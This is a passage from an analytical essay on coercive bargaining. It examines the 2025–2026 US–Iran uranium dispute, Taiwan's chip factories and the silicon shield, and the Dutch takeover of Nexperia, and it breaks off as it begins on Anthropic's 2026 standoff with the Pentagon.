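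But Obama also demanded less than his predecessor had. He accepted that Iran would continue enriching uranium, and Iran might have signed for that reason even if it trusted him no more than before. This explanation is hard to separate from greater trust, because the smaller demand was itself some evidence that he wanted to limit the programme rather than force Iran to surrender.

### The withdrawal, the stockpile and the war

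Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and the armed groups it supported. The European governments stayed in, but their companies stopped buying Iranian oil for fear of American penalties, so Iran was still complying but had lost most of the economic benefit. Iran waited a year and then broke the limits in steps, resuming enrichment to 20 percent in January 2021 and reaching 60 percent that April. President Joe Biden's administration tried to negotiate a return to the agreement, and Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden could not give.

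The IAEA estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked that day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were to meet. On 22 June American aircraft dropped fourteen of their heaviest bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and missiles hit a third site, at Isfahan. The fighting stopped two days later. The attacks wrecked much of Iran's enrichment equipment, but Iran then restricted the inspectors, who have not verified the stockpile since.

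The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while nuclear talks were making little progress. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at the Gulf states that host American bases, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 7 April. Six days later Trump announced a naval blockade of Iran's ports, as the Russian magazine Expert recounts in *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном* (2026).

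### The Islamabad memorandum

That spring the two governments gave conflicting accounts of their talks. In April Trump claimed Iran had accepted a plan for joint teams to recover the uranium and take it to the United States, which Iran's foreign ministry disputed. In May an American official said Iran had agreed in principle to dispose of the material, but as a second step. In the first step, the strait would reopen in exchange for an end to the blockade, according to CBS News' *Iran agrees in principle to dispose of highly-enriched uranium*.

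The June 2026 memorandum kept that order. The table follows the official text, which Treene, Liptak and Salem reproduce in *US releases official agreement with Iran*.

| Subject | What was to start at once | What the text left for later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fighting | Both sides and their allies stop all operations and renounce force | Withdrawal of American forces from Iran's vicinity, within 30 days of a final deal |
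| Blockade | The United States begins lifting it and finishes within 30 days, in step with the recovery of shipping | |
| Strait of Hormuz | Iran uses its "best efforts" to give merchant ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days | Who administers the strait, after talks with Oman and other Gulf states |
| Sanctions | American waivers for Iranian oil exports; no new sanctions | A schedule for ending all sanctions |
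| Money | Access to frozen funds, by a procedure still to be agreed | A reconstruction plan worth at least $300 billion |
| Uranium | Iran keeps its programme as it is and reaffirms that it won't build nuclear weapons | How to dispose of the stockpile, at minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision; whether Iran may enrich |

Under paragraph 13, talks on the right-hand column would begin only once the United States and Iran had started the first set of measures, and would continue only while they kept them up. Iran could therefore sell oil for weeks before it diluted anything. An American official said economic relief would increase as Iran's behaviour improved. Other officials played down the text and said Iran had privately made further nuclear commitments, which nobody has published.

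Accounts differ on when the memorandum was signed. Treene and colleagues report that Trump, Vice President JD Vance and the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, signed it digitally on 14 June, with a ceremony in Switzerland to follow on 19 June. Poladova (2026), in *No final deal talks without respect for commitments, Araghchi says*, reports that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it on 18 June and that it took effect the next day. Both accounts may be correct if there were two signings.

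Negotiators met in Switzerland on 21 June. On 7 July American forces began new strikes on Iran. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote the same day that talks on a final deal would not start while American threats continued. By 14 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards had declared the strait closed and the United States had resumed its blockade. Trump also proposed a 20 percent fee on cargo passing through the strait.

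Each government says the other broke the memorandum first. The United States says Iran had been firing on commercial ships, according to *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026), from China's state news agency. Iran's foreign ministry says that the American government had continuously violated its own obligations, and that Iran would match "commitment for commitment". If Iran did fire on merchant ships, that is hard to reconcile with a promise to make its best effort to protect them. The American air strikes are just as hard to reconcile with a promise not to use force, unless they answered an earlier breach. The memorandum provided for a body to monitor compliance but didn't set one up, so there was no equivalent of the IAEA's verdict in January 2016.

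### The autumn talks

In September Iran drew up a seven-step plan for reopening the strait, which Trump rejected. In October Qatar gave Iran a new draft, but a senior Iranian official said it contained unacceptable ideas and did not amount to an offer, Mills and Hafezi report in *Iran sees only unacceptable ideas in latest mediation to end war* (2026). In early November Iran sent the American government a nuclear proposal, to be discussed only after Washington met seven conditions, including an end to sanctions, the release of frozen assets and war reparations, according to *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026).

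Days later the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that the Trump administration had accepted a Pakistani and Qatari proposal to let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67 percent on its own soil. Under the other terms, which Weiss (2026) describes in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, Iran would dilute its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, perhaps with another country's help, and readmit inspectors. It would get back between $6 billion and $9 billion of its frozen money, and the blockade and the closure of the strait would end together.

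Trump had called Iran "stupid" in July 2025 for insisting on enrichment, and in April 2026 the White House still described its opposition to enrichment as a red line. By May he was reportedly willing to accept a 20-year suspension. If the November report was accurate, he had come to accept the ceiling in the agreement he left in 2018. But that report may have been wrong. Within two weeks, Al Arabiya's English service reported that the talks had stalled because the American government wanted a written guarantee that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and never resume enrichment, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*.

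On 1 December Trump told reporters, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer", and said that Iran had not lived up to its commitments (Xinhua, *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran*, 2026). He relied on the blockade instead. Qatar said the same day that it was still passing messages between the governments. On 4 December Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, repeated that the strait would stay closed until Washington met all seven conditions, with "no exceptions".

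### Why military superiority did not yield the uranium

American and Israeli aircraft could reach almost any building in Iran, but the uranium was no longer in one they could bomb effectively. European and other Western officials told Reuters that a "significant portion" of it was probably deep inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz, according to Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). Analysts who have studied satellite images think the chambers there are deeper than Fordow's. Trump has said that the mountain would be the target if he attacked again, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Ông Trump tuyên bố không tìm kiếm thỏa thuận*.

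Bombs could close the tunnels and keep Iran from the uranium for a while, but Iran could dig its way back in. To remove the uranium, American soldiers and specialists would have to hold a site far inland while they excavated it. The joint recovery plan that Trump described in April would have needed Iran's consent, which suggests that his administration didn't want to take the uranium by force.

Iran can also spread the cylinders around. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has divided them among five hiding places, each with enough uranium for two bombs, and that an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one survives. Unlike a lock, burial and dispersal make a successful attack less likely, so they work even against a stronger party that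 only wants the technology destroyed.

Without inspectors, nobody outside Iran can count what is left after an attack, which strengthens both defences. It also makes a deal less valuable to the American government. If Iran handed over 300 kilograms, American officials couldn't reliably tell whether another 140 remained in a tunnel. Iran would have to give up some of this protection before anyone could verify a deal, and it has said it won't readmit inspectors while the war continues.

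Iran relies on the threat of retaliation to protect the sites that it can't hide. Its forces fired more than 7,000 missiles and drones at the Gulf states during the war, by those states' own count, and their governments warned Trump that more bombing could bring attacks on their energy plants. The likely victims are America's partners rather than America itself, as with North Korea's threat to Seoul. Unlike North Korea, which didn't have to use its guns, Iran has been using its weapons for months, with mixed results. Gulf producers exported about 13 million barrels of oil a day in November, roughly 80 percent of the pre-war level, and two-thirds of that went through the strait in American-protected convoys, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. On 1 December Ghalibaf threatened to stop other countries' exports too, whether the oil was "on a ship, at a dock, or in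 a pipeline".

### What another promise would cost

In November Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be "if it is violated two months later and war resumes", according to NDTV Profit's *Iran's Foreign Minister Araghchi Outlines US Deal Terms, Dismisses Any Agreement*. By his count, fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement. If the agreement took effect on the date Poladova gives, the gap before the 7 July strikes was 18 days. One of his deputies, Kazem Gharibabadi, counted at least three American breaches in a year and a half, according to Iran's Mehr News in *Iran doesn't trust U.S. at negotiating table*. Both men have an interest in making this complaint, but Israel did attack in June 2025 two days before a negotiating session was due, and the February strikes also came during a period of talks.

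Every broken agreement shortens the time Iran expects the next one to last, and so raises what it wants in advance. Suppose Iran values keeping its stockpile at 60, and sanctions relief at 10 for each month the deal lasts. If it expects the deal to last a year, the relief is worth 120 and it has good reason to sign. If it expects the deal to last two months, the relief is worth only 20, and it will want at least 40 more in advance.

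Stronger wording probably wouldn't reduce Iran's demands much. The memorandum promised that the Security Council would endorse a final deal in a binding resolution, but the council had endorsed the 2015 agreement too, and Trump left it anyway. An American promise is also less reassuring if Israel can ignore it. The memorandum covered each side's allies, but CBS News reports in *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* that Trump said on 4 December it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. He has also said that a change of leadership in Iran would be "fine". The assurance dilemma applies here too, because such statements may frighten Iran's leaders but give them no reason to think that complying would make them safer.

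American officials distrust Iran too. Iran hid nuclear sites for years before the 2015 agreement, and they believe it fired on ships under the 2026 one. They also want something in advance, namely verifiable nuclear commitments.

Politics inside Iran makes this worse. Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat who worked on the nuclear talks, told Reuters that Ghalibaf had suffered politically for his part in the June memorandum, and that "everyone is scared of being the softest hardliner". European officials suggested that the two governments might make their concessions to the Gulf states rather than to each other, so that Iran could present the terms as a regional settlement.

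### Who moves first

The two sides' positions on the uranium in 2026 were not always far apart. The memorandum's minimum was dilution inside Iran under international supervision. Araghchi said in November that he was open to a solution for the 60 percent stock as long as the material stayed in the country, and dilution on site would meet that condition. Diluting 440 kilograms from 60 percent to 3.67 percent with natural uranium would produce nearly 9 tonnes, more than forty times what the 2015 agreement allowed Iran to keep, but negotiators can usually settle a quantity if they agree on the rest.

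Iran and the United States could not agree on the order of steps, and in mid-November all of Reuters' sources said the talks were stuck on this. Iran wanted the blockade lifted, its assets released and its oil sales restored before substantive talks began. It would then reopen the strait and promise only to discuss the nuclear programme later. The United States wanted both sides to act at the same time, with verifiable nuclear commitments from the start. European officials sided with the United States on this and called Iran's order unacceptable.

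Iran's offer to speed things up did not address the objection. Araghchi cut the original seven-day timetable to two days and said he would accept one day, or even two hours, according to Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah, in *Araghchi*. The American government would carry out all its commitments on the first day, and on the second Iran would reopen the strait and nuclear talks would begin. The American government would then wait less time for the strait to reopen after meeting its commitments, but it would still have given up most of its leverage before the nuclear talks started.

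Each government in the dispute wants to delay the step that it could not take back. The American government cannot recover money that Iran has already spent, and Iran would have to enrich diluted uranium all over again with whatever equipment the bombing left. Lifting the blockade and ending the threats to shipping are easier to reverse. Trump announced the renewed blockade on a Monday in July, and the navy was due to enforce it the next day. Iran can threaten ships again about as fast, so the two sides could exchange these steps at the same moment without much risk.

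The obvious remedy is to make the exchange in instalments, which suits uranium well. Iran could dilute 44 kilograms a month for ten months, and the American government could release $600 million to $900 million each time, which adds up to the sum in the November proposal. Ukraine and Russia kept a similar exchange going for over two years. But monthly dilution requires inspectors on site from the first month and a starting count of the whole stock that both sides accept, and Iran will not allow either until the war is over.

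### Did the pressure work?

American officials argue that force and economic pain got Iran to shift its position when talks had not. In May an official told CBS News that, after the first six weeks of fighting, Iran was making "serious accommodations" on points it had previously refused to discuss. By November another official was saying that the blockade was hurting Iran so badly that Trump did not need major combat operations. Iranian consumer prices in October were 88.7 percent higher than a year earlier. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told other foreign ministers that sustained pressure was a third option between renewed war and a weak deal.

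In June 2026 Iran agreed to dilute its stockpile of enriched uranium, a real concession from a government that had spent four years building it up. But it had accepted much more in 2015, without a war, when it shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium and let inspectors monitor the rest. This comparison makes the 2015 agreement look a little better than it was, because its limits on centrifuges would have begun to lapse by early 2026. Even so, Iran never carried out the concession it made in June 2026.

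European officials told Reuters that the campaign had made matters worse. One, briefed by his country's intelligence agency, said it had "achieved the opposite of what was intended" by strengthening Iran's most hardline leaders and aggravating the nuclear problem. Another said that Iran now had every incentive to pursue a secret programme to protect itself from further attacks. These officials spoke anonymously, and they can't know what Iran would have done without the bombing. The stockpile had already been growing since 2021 while inspectors watched, and Iran can now enrich far less than it could before June 2025. But the officials' view is hard to dispute when it comes to the whereabouts of the material. In June 2025 the IAEA could estimate Iran's 60 percent uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, whereas by November 2026 Western governments were relying on intelligence reports that much of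 it was probably inside one mountain.

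## Chip production: Taiwan's factories and the Dutch seizure of Nexperia

Taiwan's chip factories are enormous and well within range of Chinese missiles. Unlike Iran's enriched uranium, they can't be hidden inside a mountain, but they would be much harder for an invader to use. Taiwan also faces pressure from its protector, the United States, which has threatened tariffs to make Taiwanese companies build factories there. Nobody has yet tried to seize a factory in Taiwan, but the Dutch authorities took control of a chipmaker, Nexperia, in autumn 2025. They could not control the plant that finished most of its chips, because it was in China.

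### Why a captured factory would soon stop

Nvidia and most other companies that design advanced chips have no factories and rely on contract manufacturers. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC took 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). South Korea's Samsung came second with 5.9 percent, and China's SMIC third with 5.4 percent.

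Those figures cover every kind of chip, so they understate how much AI depends on Taiwan. *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, a May 2024 Bloomberg story published in the Bangkok Post, put Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips at around 90 percent. Orders for AI servers already fill TSMC's advanced production lines, and no other company has the capacity to take over that work.

TSMC prints the smallest features of these chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Each machine is about the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million. Bloomberg's sources said that the machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. TSMC's engineers do some of the routine maintenance, so the machines might keep running after ASML's staff left, but not for long.

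Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, parts and software. Japanese companies, for example, make most of the light-sensitive coating that EUV machines print patterns on. The coating spoils in storage, so an invader couldn't keep the factories running from a large stockpile.

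The factories also need people who know how to run them. According to Evertiq's *ASML*, the "small army of technicians" behind the EUV machines is unlikely to stay through an invasion. An occupier could force some engineers to come to work, but it would struggle to tell an honest mistake from sabotage, and small errors add up over many production steps. If a wafer, the silicon disc from which chips are cut, goes through 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of wafers come out usable. At 99.9 percent, only about 37 percent do.

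A captured factory would therefore be nearly worthless as a source of chips within a few months. China might still learn something from the machines. It is trying to develop its own EUV technology, and its engineers could take a captured machine apart even if it never printed another chip.

### The remote shut-off

ASML can reportedly stop TSMC's machines sooner by disabling them remotely. According to Bloomberg, ASML gave the Dutch government this assurance when asked, and American officials had privately worried about what would happen to the machines in an invasion. The Dutch government had also simulated an invasion to judge the risk. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

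TNW (2024), an Amsterdam technology outlet, reports that ASML might shut off TSMC's EUV machines remotely through the software updates it supplies during maintenance. The Tom's Hardware headline *TSMC's EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* is an exaggeration, since Bloomberg described a shut-off, which would leave the machine intact.

The shut-off adds less protection than it seems to, because the machines would fail without ASML anyway. It would deny an invader the last few weeks or months of production, but it wouldn't stop anyone from studying the hardware. ASML could presumably also reverse it, so China would have a reason to put pressure on ASML or the Dutch government after an invasion. Taiwan's government would have little say. Much also depends on who controls the restrictions that some researchers want to build into AI chips to verify agreements.

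Publicity is probably the most useful thing about the shut-off, since Bloomberg's story let Beijing know about it without showing how it works.

### Does the silicon shield deter Beijing?

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" around 2000. It stands for the claims that China won't attack Taiwan, because a war would stop the chip factories that Chinese industry needs, and that the United States will defend Taiwan, because American industry needs them too.

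China had a lot to lose in 2021, when the American political scientists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris considered the question. They cited an estimate that Chinese factories had made only 6 percent of the chips China used in 2020. Two developments have since weakened the shield. American export controls now keep the best AI chips from Chinese buyers, apart from what smugglers bring in, so China would lose less if Taiwan's factories stopped. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is also growing fast, with sales up 20 percent in a single quarter of 2026.

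The larger difficulty is that Beijing wants Taiwan mainly for reasons other than chips. The Communist government has claimed the island since 1949, long before TSMC was founded in 1987. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, stresses how highly China's leaders value Taiwan itself. Its analyst Mike Sweeney described a battle over the island as a fight over "the core conception of modern China's soul".

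Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing values Taiwan at 200, including 20 for working chip factories, and thinks an invasion has a 70% chance of success. Before subtracting war losses, the invasion is then worth 140 if the factories survive and 126 if they don't. Whether the factories survive therefore changes Beijing's decision only if it expects war losses between 126 and 140. If it expected smaller losses, it would invade either way, and if it expected larger ones, it wouldn't invade even if it could capture the factories intact.

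This leaves out the damage to China's own industry, which would make the shield stronger, and to America's, which could make it weaker. Tom's Hardware argues that depriving the United States of advanced chips might be motive enough for an attack, even if China got none of them. A shut-off would then achieve part of the invader's aim.

### "Broken Nest"

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan and the United States ensure that Taiwan's chip factories would be lost if China invaded. They think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if American forces intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to take 24 hours to respond.

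McKinney and Harris therefore want to deter China from invading Taiwan by making victory painful. Taiwan would prepare to destroy TSMC's factories, and the United States and its allies would plan to evacuate the engineers. China's high-tech industries would lose their main supplier in the middle of a war, and the economic damage would last for years. The proposal also includes Taiwanese missiles aimed at Chinese chip factories, sanctions, guerrilla resistance, and a hint that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris don't expect any one of these measures to be enough by itself.

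Along with the threats, the proposal calls for the American government to restate that it has no plans to support an independent Taiwanese state, so that Beijing wouldn't think it must attack soon or lose the island for good.

McKinney and Harris acknowledge that China might not believe Taiwan would carry out the plan. Once Chinese troops had landed, destroying the factories could no longer prevent the invasion, and it would ruin the economy of people who had to go on living there. Taiwan's leaders might prefer to surrender the factories intact in return for better terms. To remove that choice, McKinney and Harris suggest a mechanism that would destroy the factories automatically once an invasion was confirmed. They also cite Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck the iron mines that supplied Germany. Germany never invaded, but Sweden was selling it the ore, so the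 threat may not be the reason.

An automatic trigger could go off by mistake. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one accident within twenty years would be about 18 percent. A less sensitive trigger would be safer, but it might not respond to a blockade, which could cut off Taiwan's essential supplies without any troops landing.

*Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, in The National Interest, argues that demolishing the factories would favour China because Taiwan's forces need advanced chips for their missiles. That is doubtful, since most missiles use older chips, which Taiwan could stockpile. The article's recommendation of a chip embargo is more persuasive, because an embargo would hurt China without destroying anything in Taiwan. Demolition would also hit American companies at least as hard as Chinese ones, since customers in North America provide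 roughly three quarters of TSMC's revenue.

Taiwanese officials have shown no interest in destroying TSMC's factories. In 2022 the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau told legislators that this was unnecessary, because TSMC couldn't produce advanced chips without foreign equipment and parts. In 2023, after an American congressman talked about blowing up the factories, the defence minister said that Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate it.

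The bureau's argument is hard to rebut. If a captured factory will stop anyway, blowing it up would only make the stoppage last longer. Foreign suppliers could restart an idle factory after a settlement, but they would need years to rebuild a destroyed one. That delay would add to China's losses and far more to Taiwan's.

McKinney and Harris have a better reply to the objection that nationalism makes Beijing impossible to deter. They admit that China might invade Taiwan whatever the consequences, but note that it has put up with the present situation for decades, and that an invasion could wreck its leaders' economic goals for 2035 and 2049. In 1975 Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger that he wouldn't take Taiwan even if the Americans sent it back, because it was "not wantable". McKinney and Harris's strategy aims to keep Taiwan unwantable to Beijing.

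### Pressure from Taiwan's protector

The United States has had no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan since 1980, though it sells the island weapons and may well fight for it. Taiwan depends heavily on this unwritten protection, so it can't easily refuse American demands on other subjects.

In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said he wanted half of Taiwan's chip production to move to the United States. He suggested that Taiwan was considering this in exchange for "some kind of security guarantee" (Ars Technica, *Taiwan rejects Trump’s demand to shift 50% of chip manufacturing into US*, 2025). Taiwan's vice premier and chief negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, denied that the two sides had discussed it.

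Taiwan and the United States signed a memorandum on investment on 15 January 2026. Lutnick told CNBC that month that he aimed to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and that tariffs would probably rise to 100 percent otherwise. In February Cheng called the 40 percent goal "impossible", according to The Star's *Taiwan says 40% shift of chip capacity to US is 'impossible'* (2026). She said that Taiwan's science parks would not move, but that Taiwan would help the United States build its own industrial cluster. The two sides also reached a broader trade agreement in February.

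The terms in the table come from the U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* and the Office of the United States Trade Representative's (USTR) *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*.

| Subject | What the two sides agreed | Position in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | Taiwanese companies invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production | TSMC alone plans $265 billion |
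| Credit | Taiwan guarantees at least $250 billion in credit for further investment | Taiwan plans to raise billions of dollars for industrial parks in the United States |
| General tariffs | In most cases no more than 15 percent, down from 20 percent | 10 percent for now; 15 percent proposed |
| Chip tariffs | Exemptions for companies that build American factories | Washington has not announced the tariffs |
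| Purchases | Taiwan plans to buy $84.8 billion of American energy, aircraft and power equipment from 2025 to 2029 | Taiwan is investing $4.4 billion in an Alaskan gas project, with details still to settle |

Taiwan avoided Lutnick's main demand, since neither fact sheet contains a target for the share of production that must move. But neither contains a promise to defend Taiwan, which he had suggested as an incentive.

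The chip exemptions may achieve part of what Lutnick wanted. While a Taiwanese company is building an American factory, it can import 2.5 times the planned capacity free of the chip tariff. Once the factory is finished, the multiple falls to 1.5, so a company with capacity for 100,000 wafers a year could import another 150,000 duty-free. If it sold all 250,000 wafers to American customers and imported nothing beyond its quota, it would be making 40 percent of its American supply in the United States. This matches Lutnick's figure, perhaps by coincidence, though he was talking about Taiwan's entire supply chain.

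It is hard to tell how much investment the threat produced. TSMC had announced $165 billion of American projects in March 2025, ten months before the memorandum. It may have planned some of that investment to head off tariffs, and some in response to American subsidies and customers.

### Where the agreement stands

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the general tariffs that Taiwan had negotiated to reduce. Taiwan kept to the agreement, though it might have used the ruling to ask for better terms. Meanwhile, the American government rebuilt its tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which covers unfair trade practices.

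On 23 July USTR set a 10 percent duty on Taiwanese goods over imports made with forced labour. On 25 November it proposed replacing that duty with a 15 percent one over excess industrial capacity. *美產能過剩301稅率15％不疊加 政院：並非最終稅率* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that USTR also listed an alternative rate of 25 percent in case it is dissatisfied with Taiwan's commitments. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027. ABC Color's *Taiwán confía en mantener aranceles pactados con EE.UU* (2026) reports that Taiwan's farm goods and traditional manufactures, just over a fifth of its exports to the United States, will remain subject to a 10 percent duty until USTR sets the final rate.

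Chips and other technology products make up over 70 percent of those exports. They fall under Section 232 of a different law, which allows tariffs on national security grounds, and the court's ruling did not affect that section. This is probably the main reason Taiwan didn't try to reopen the deal. Cheng told reporters on 26 November that there would be no renegotiation, according to Boursorama's *Taïwan se dit confiant quant au maintien des droits de douane*. In June she had asked the American side to settle Taiwan's quotas and exemptions before any chip tariffs began, and hoped for a late start to the tariffs, "the later the better" (CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026)).

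The delay suits both governments. A 100 percent tariff on Taiwanese chips would be very expensive for American companies building AI data centres that have nowhere else to buy them. This makes Lutnick's threat less believable, though he can keep using it as long as the tariff remains unannounced.

Taiwan has made further concessions in the meantime. In October its economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that shipping restricted AI hardware to China would become a crime. He said Taiwan was aligning more closely with American controls because of commitments in the trade agreement, The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* reports. The change would help the American government enforce its export controls, but would also reduce China's stake in keeping Taiwan's factories open.

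### Does moving factories abroad weaken Taiwan?

Fearon's model, in which concessions change future bargaining power, fits Taiwan's position well. Each chip factory built in the United States makes the country a little less dependent on Taiwan, so Taiwan may have less to bargain with when the next demand comes. Taiwan can't take the factories back if Washington later raises tariffs or loses interest in defending it.

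But Taiwan may not lose American protection gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would lose 500 if Taiwan's factories stopped, that it has other reasons to defend the island worth 100, and that defending it would cost 300. If American factories replaced 40 percent of the supply, the loss would fall to 300, and defending Taiwan would be worth 400, still more than the cost. Defending it would stop being worthwhile only if they replaced more than 60 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but Taiwan could probably give up a good deal of production before it lost its protector, and the limit would be hard to identify in advance.

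Cheng replies that Taiwan's capacity, including planned projects, will far exceed what its companies build in the United States or anywhere else. If she is right, the United States will still depend on the island for years. But she is describing Taiwan's own plans, and Washington may demand more. Its demand fell from 50 percent to 40 percent, and the agreement that followed set no share, which suggests that refusal has worked so far.

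Relocation might also make Taiwan slightly safer in one respect, because factories in Arizona would reduce what China could gain from an attack if its motive were to deprive American companies of chips. But those factories would also give Americans less reason to prevent an attack. I expect that effect to matter more, since chips seem to rank higher among Washington's reasons to care about Taiwan than among Beijing's.

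### The Dutch take control of Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips such as diodes and transistors, which sell for pennies and go into cars by the hundred. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain. Before the dispute, a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, cut the wafers into chips and packaged them for about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Chinese electronics company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

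On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics ministry used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to bar Nexperia from making significant changes to its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff for a year. The ministry feared that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China. Within days the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, suspended Zhang and put Wingtech's shares under independent management.

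American pressure may have contributed to the seizure. According to court papers, American officials told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang if it wanted an exemption from export restrictions. The Dutch government says it acted on its own judgement.

China soon banned exports of the chips finished in Dongguan. Carmakers ran short of chips, and Honda halted a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. In October Nexperia's Chinese units stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen. Headquarters accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). It also stopped sending them wafers.

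The ministry suspended its order in November, about seven weeks after issuing it, and Beijing eased the export ban. IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026) notes that Wingtech still didn't get its shares back. The Enterprise Chamber ruled in February 2026 that its own measures would stay in place until a formal investigation into the company ended.

China's counter-threat worked on the minister, who could lift his own order but couldn't overrule the court, so he couldn't give China what it wanted most. Pauly describes divided authority among those who make threats, but in this case the division was on the Dutch side, and it limited what China could gain.

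### One company in two halves

A year after the takeover, Nexperia's Chinese business was operating separately from headquarters. It had found other sources of wafers and was qualifying Chinese suppliers. After headquarters blocked employees' accounts in March 2026, the Chinese business rebuilt its main information systems and now holds all the data itself, according to *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. In October, headquarters said its requests for the Chinese units' financial data had received no substantive response (Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026)).

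The two sides are also fighting in court. In May Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in a Dongguan court for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. In August the court froze 2.14 billion yuan worth of stakes that Nexperia and its equipment arm hold in five Chinese subsidiaries. The freeze lasts until August 2029. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese units in Amsterdam for $2 billion in damages, alleging that the defendants built a rival supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claims.

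Legal control did get the Dutch authorities much of what they wanted. It removed Zhang and kept the European factories, patents and research out of Wingtech's hands. It also hurt Wingtech badly. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 fell by more than 90 percent from a year earlier, and its auditor couldn't verify 57 percent of its assets.

But a Dutch court order couldn't make managers in Dongguan obey, pay their bills or share their financial records. The ministry had wanted to stop production from moving to China, but the takeover gave the Chinese business a strong reason to build a complete supply chain there. Nexperia's lawyers would say that Wingtech had been planning this all along, but even if so, the seizure probably sped it up.

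An invader of Taiwan would have a similar problem with foreign suppliers, but it would be much harder to solve. Nexperia's Chinese arm could replace its European wafer supplier within a year because many companies can make wafers for simple transistors, whereas only ASML sells EUV machines and the parts that keep them running. Dependence on foreign suppliers protects a factory only while those suppliers are hard to replace, and China is working to replace them.

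Nexperia's court-appointed managers proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations and a minority stake in the rest, while outside investors took majority control outside China. Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* reports that Wingtech called this "an expropriation". By mid-November the managers were preparing to sound out investors about a majority or minority stake, and a Dutch court had ordered Wingtech not to interfere, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The managers deny that they plan to divide the company. If they did agree with Wingtech to split off the Chinese operations, the deal could not close before August 2029 unless the court in Dongguan lifted its freeze.

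## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

In February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, three days to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. He said that if it refused, he would either bar it from government work as a risk to national security or compel it to supply the model under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth barred it from government work.

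Anthropic had no technical defence like Iran's tunnels or ASML's remote shut-off. Copies of Claude were already running on military systems, and the company could not see what they were doing or switch them off. It could only withhold its consent to certain uses and its work on future models.

### A contract with two limits

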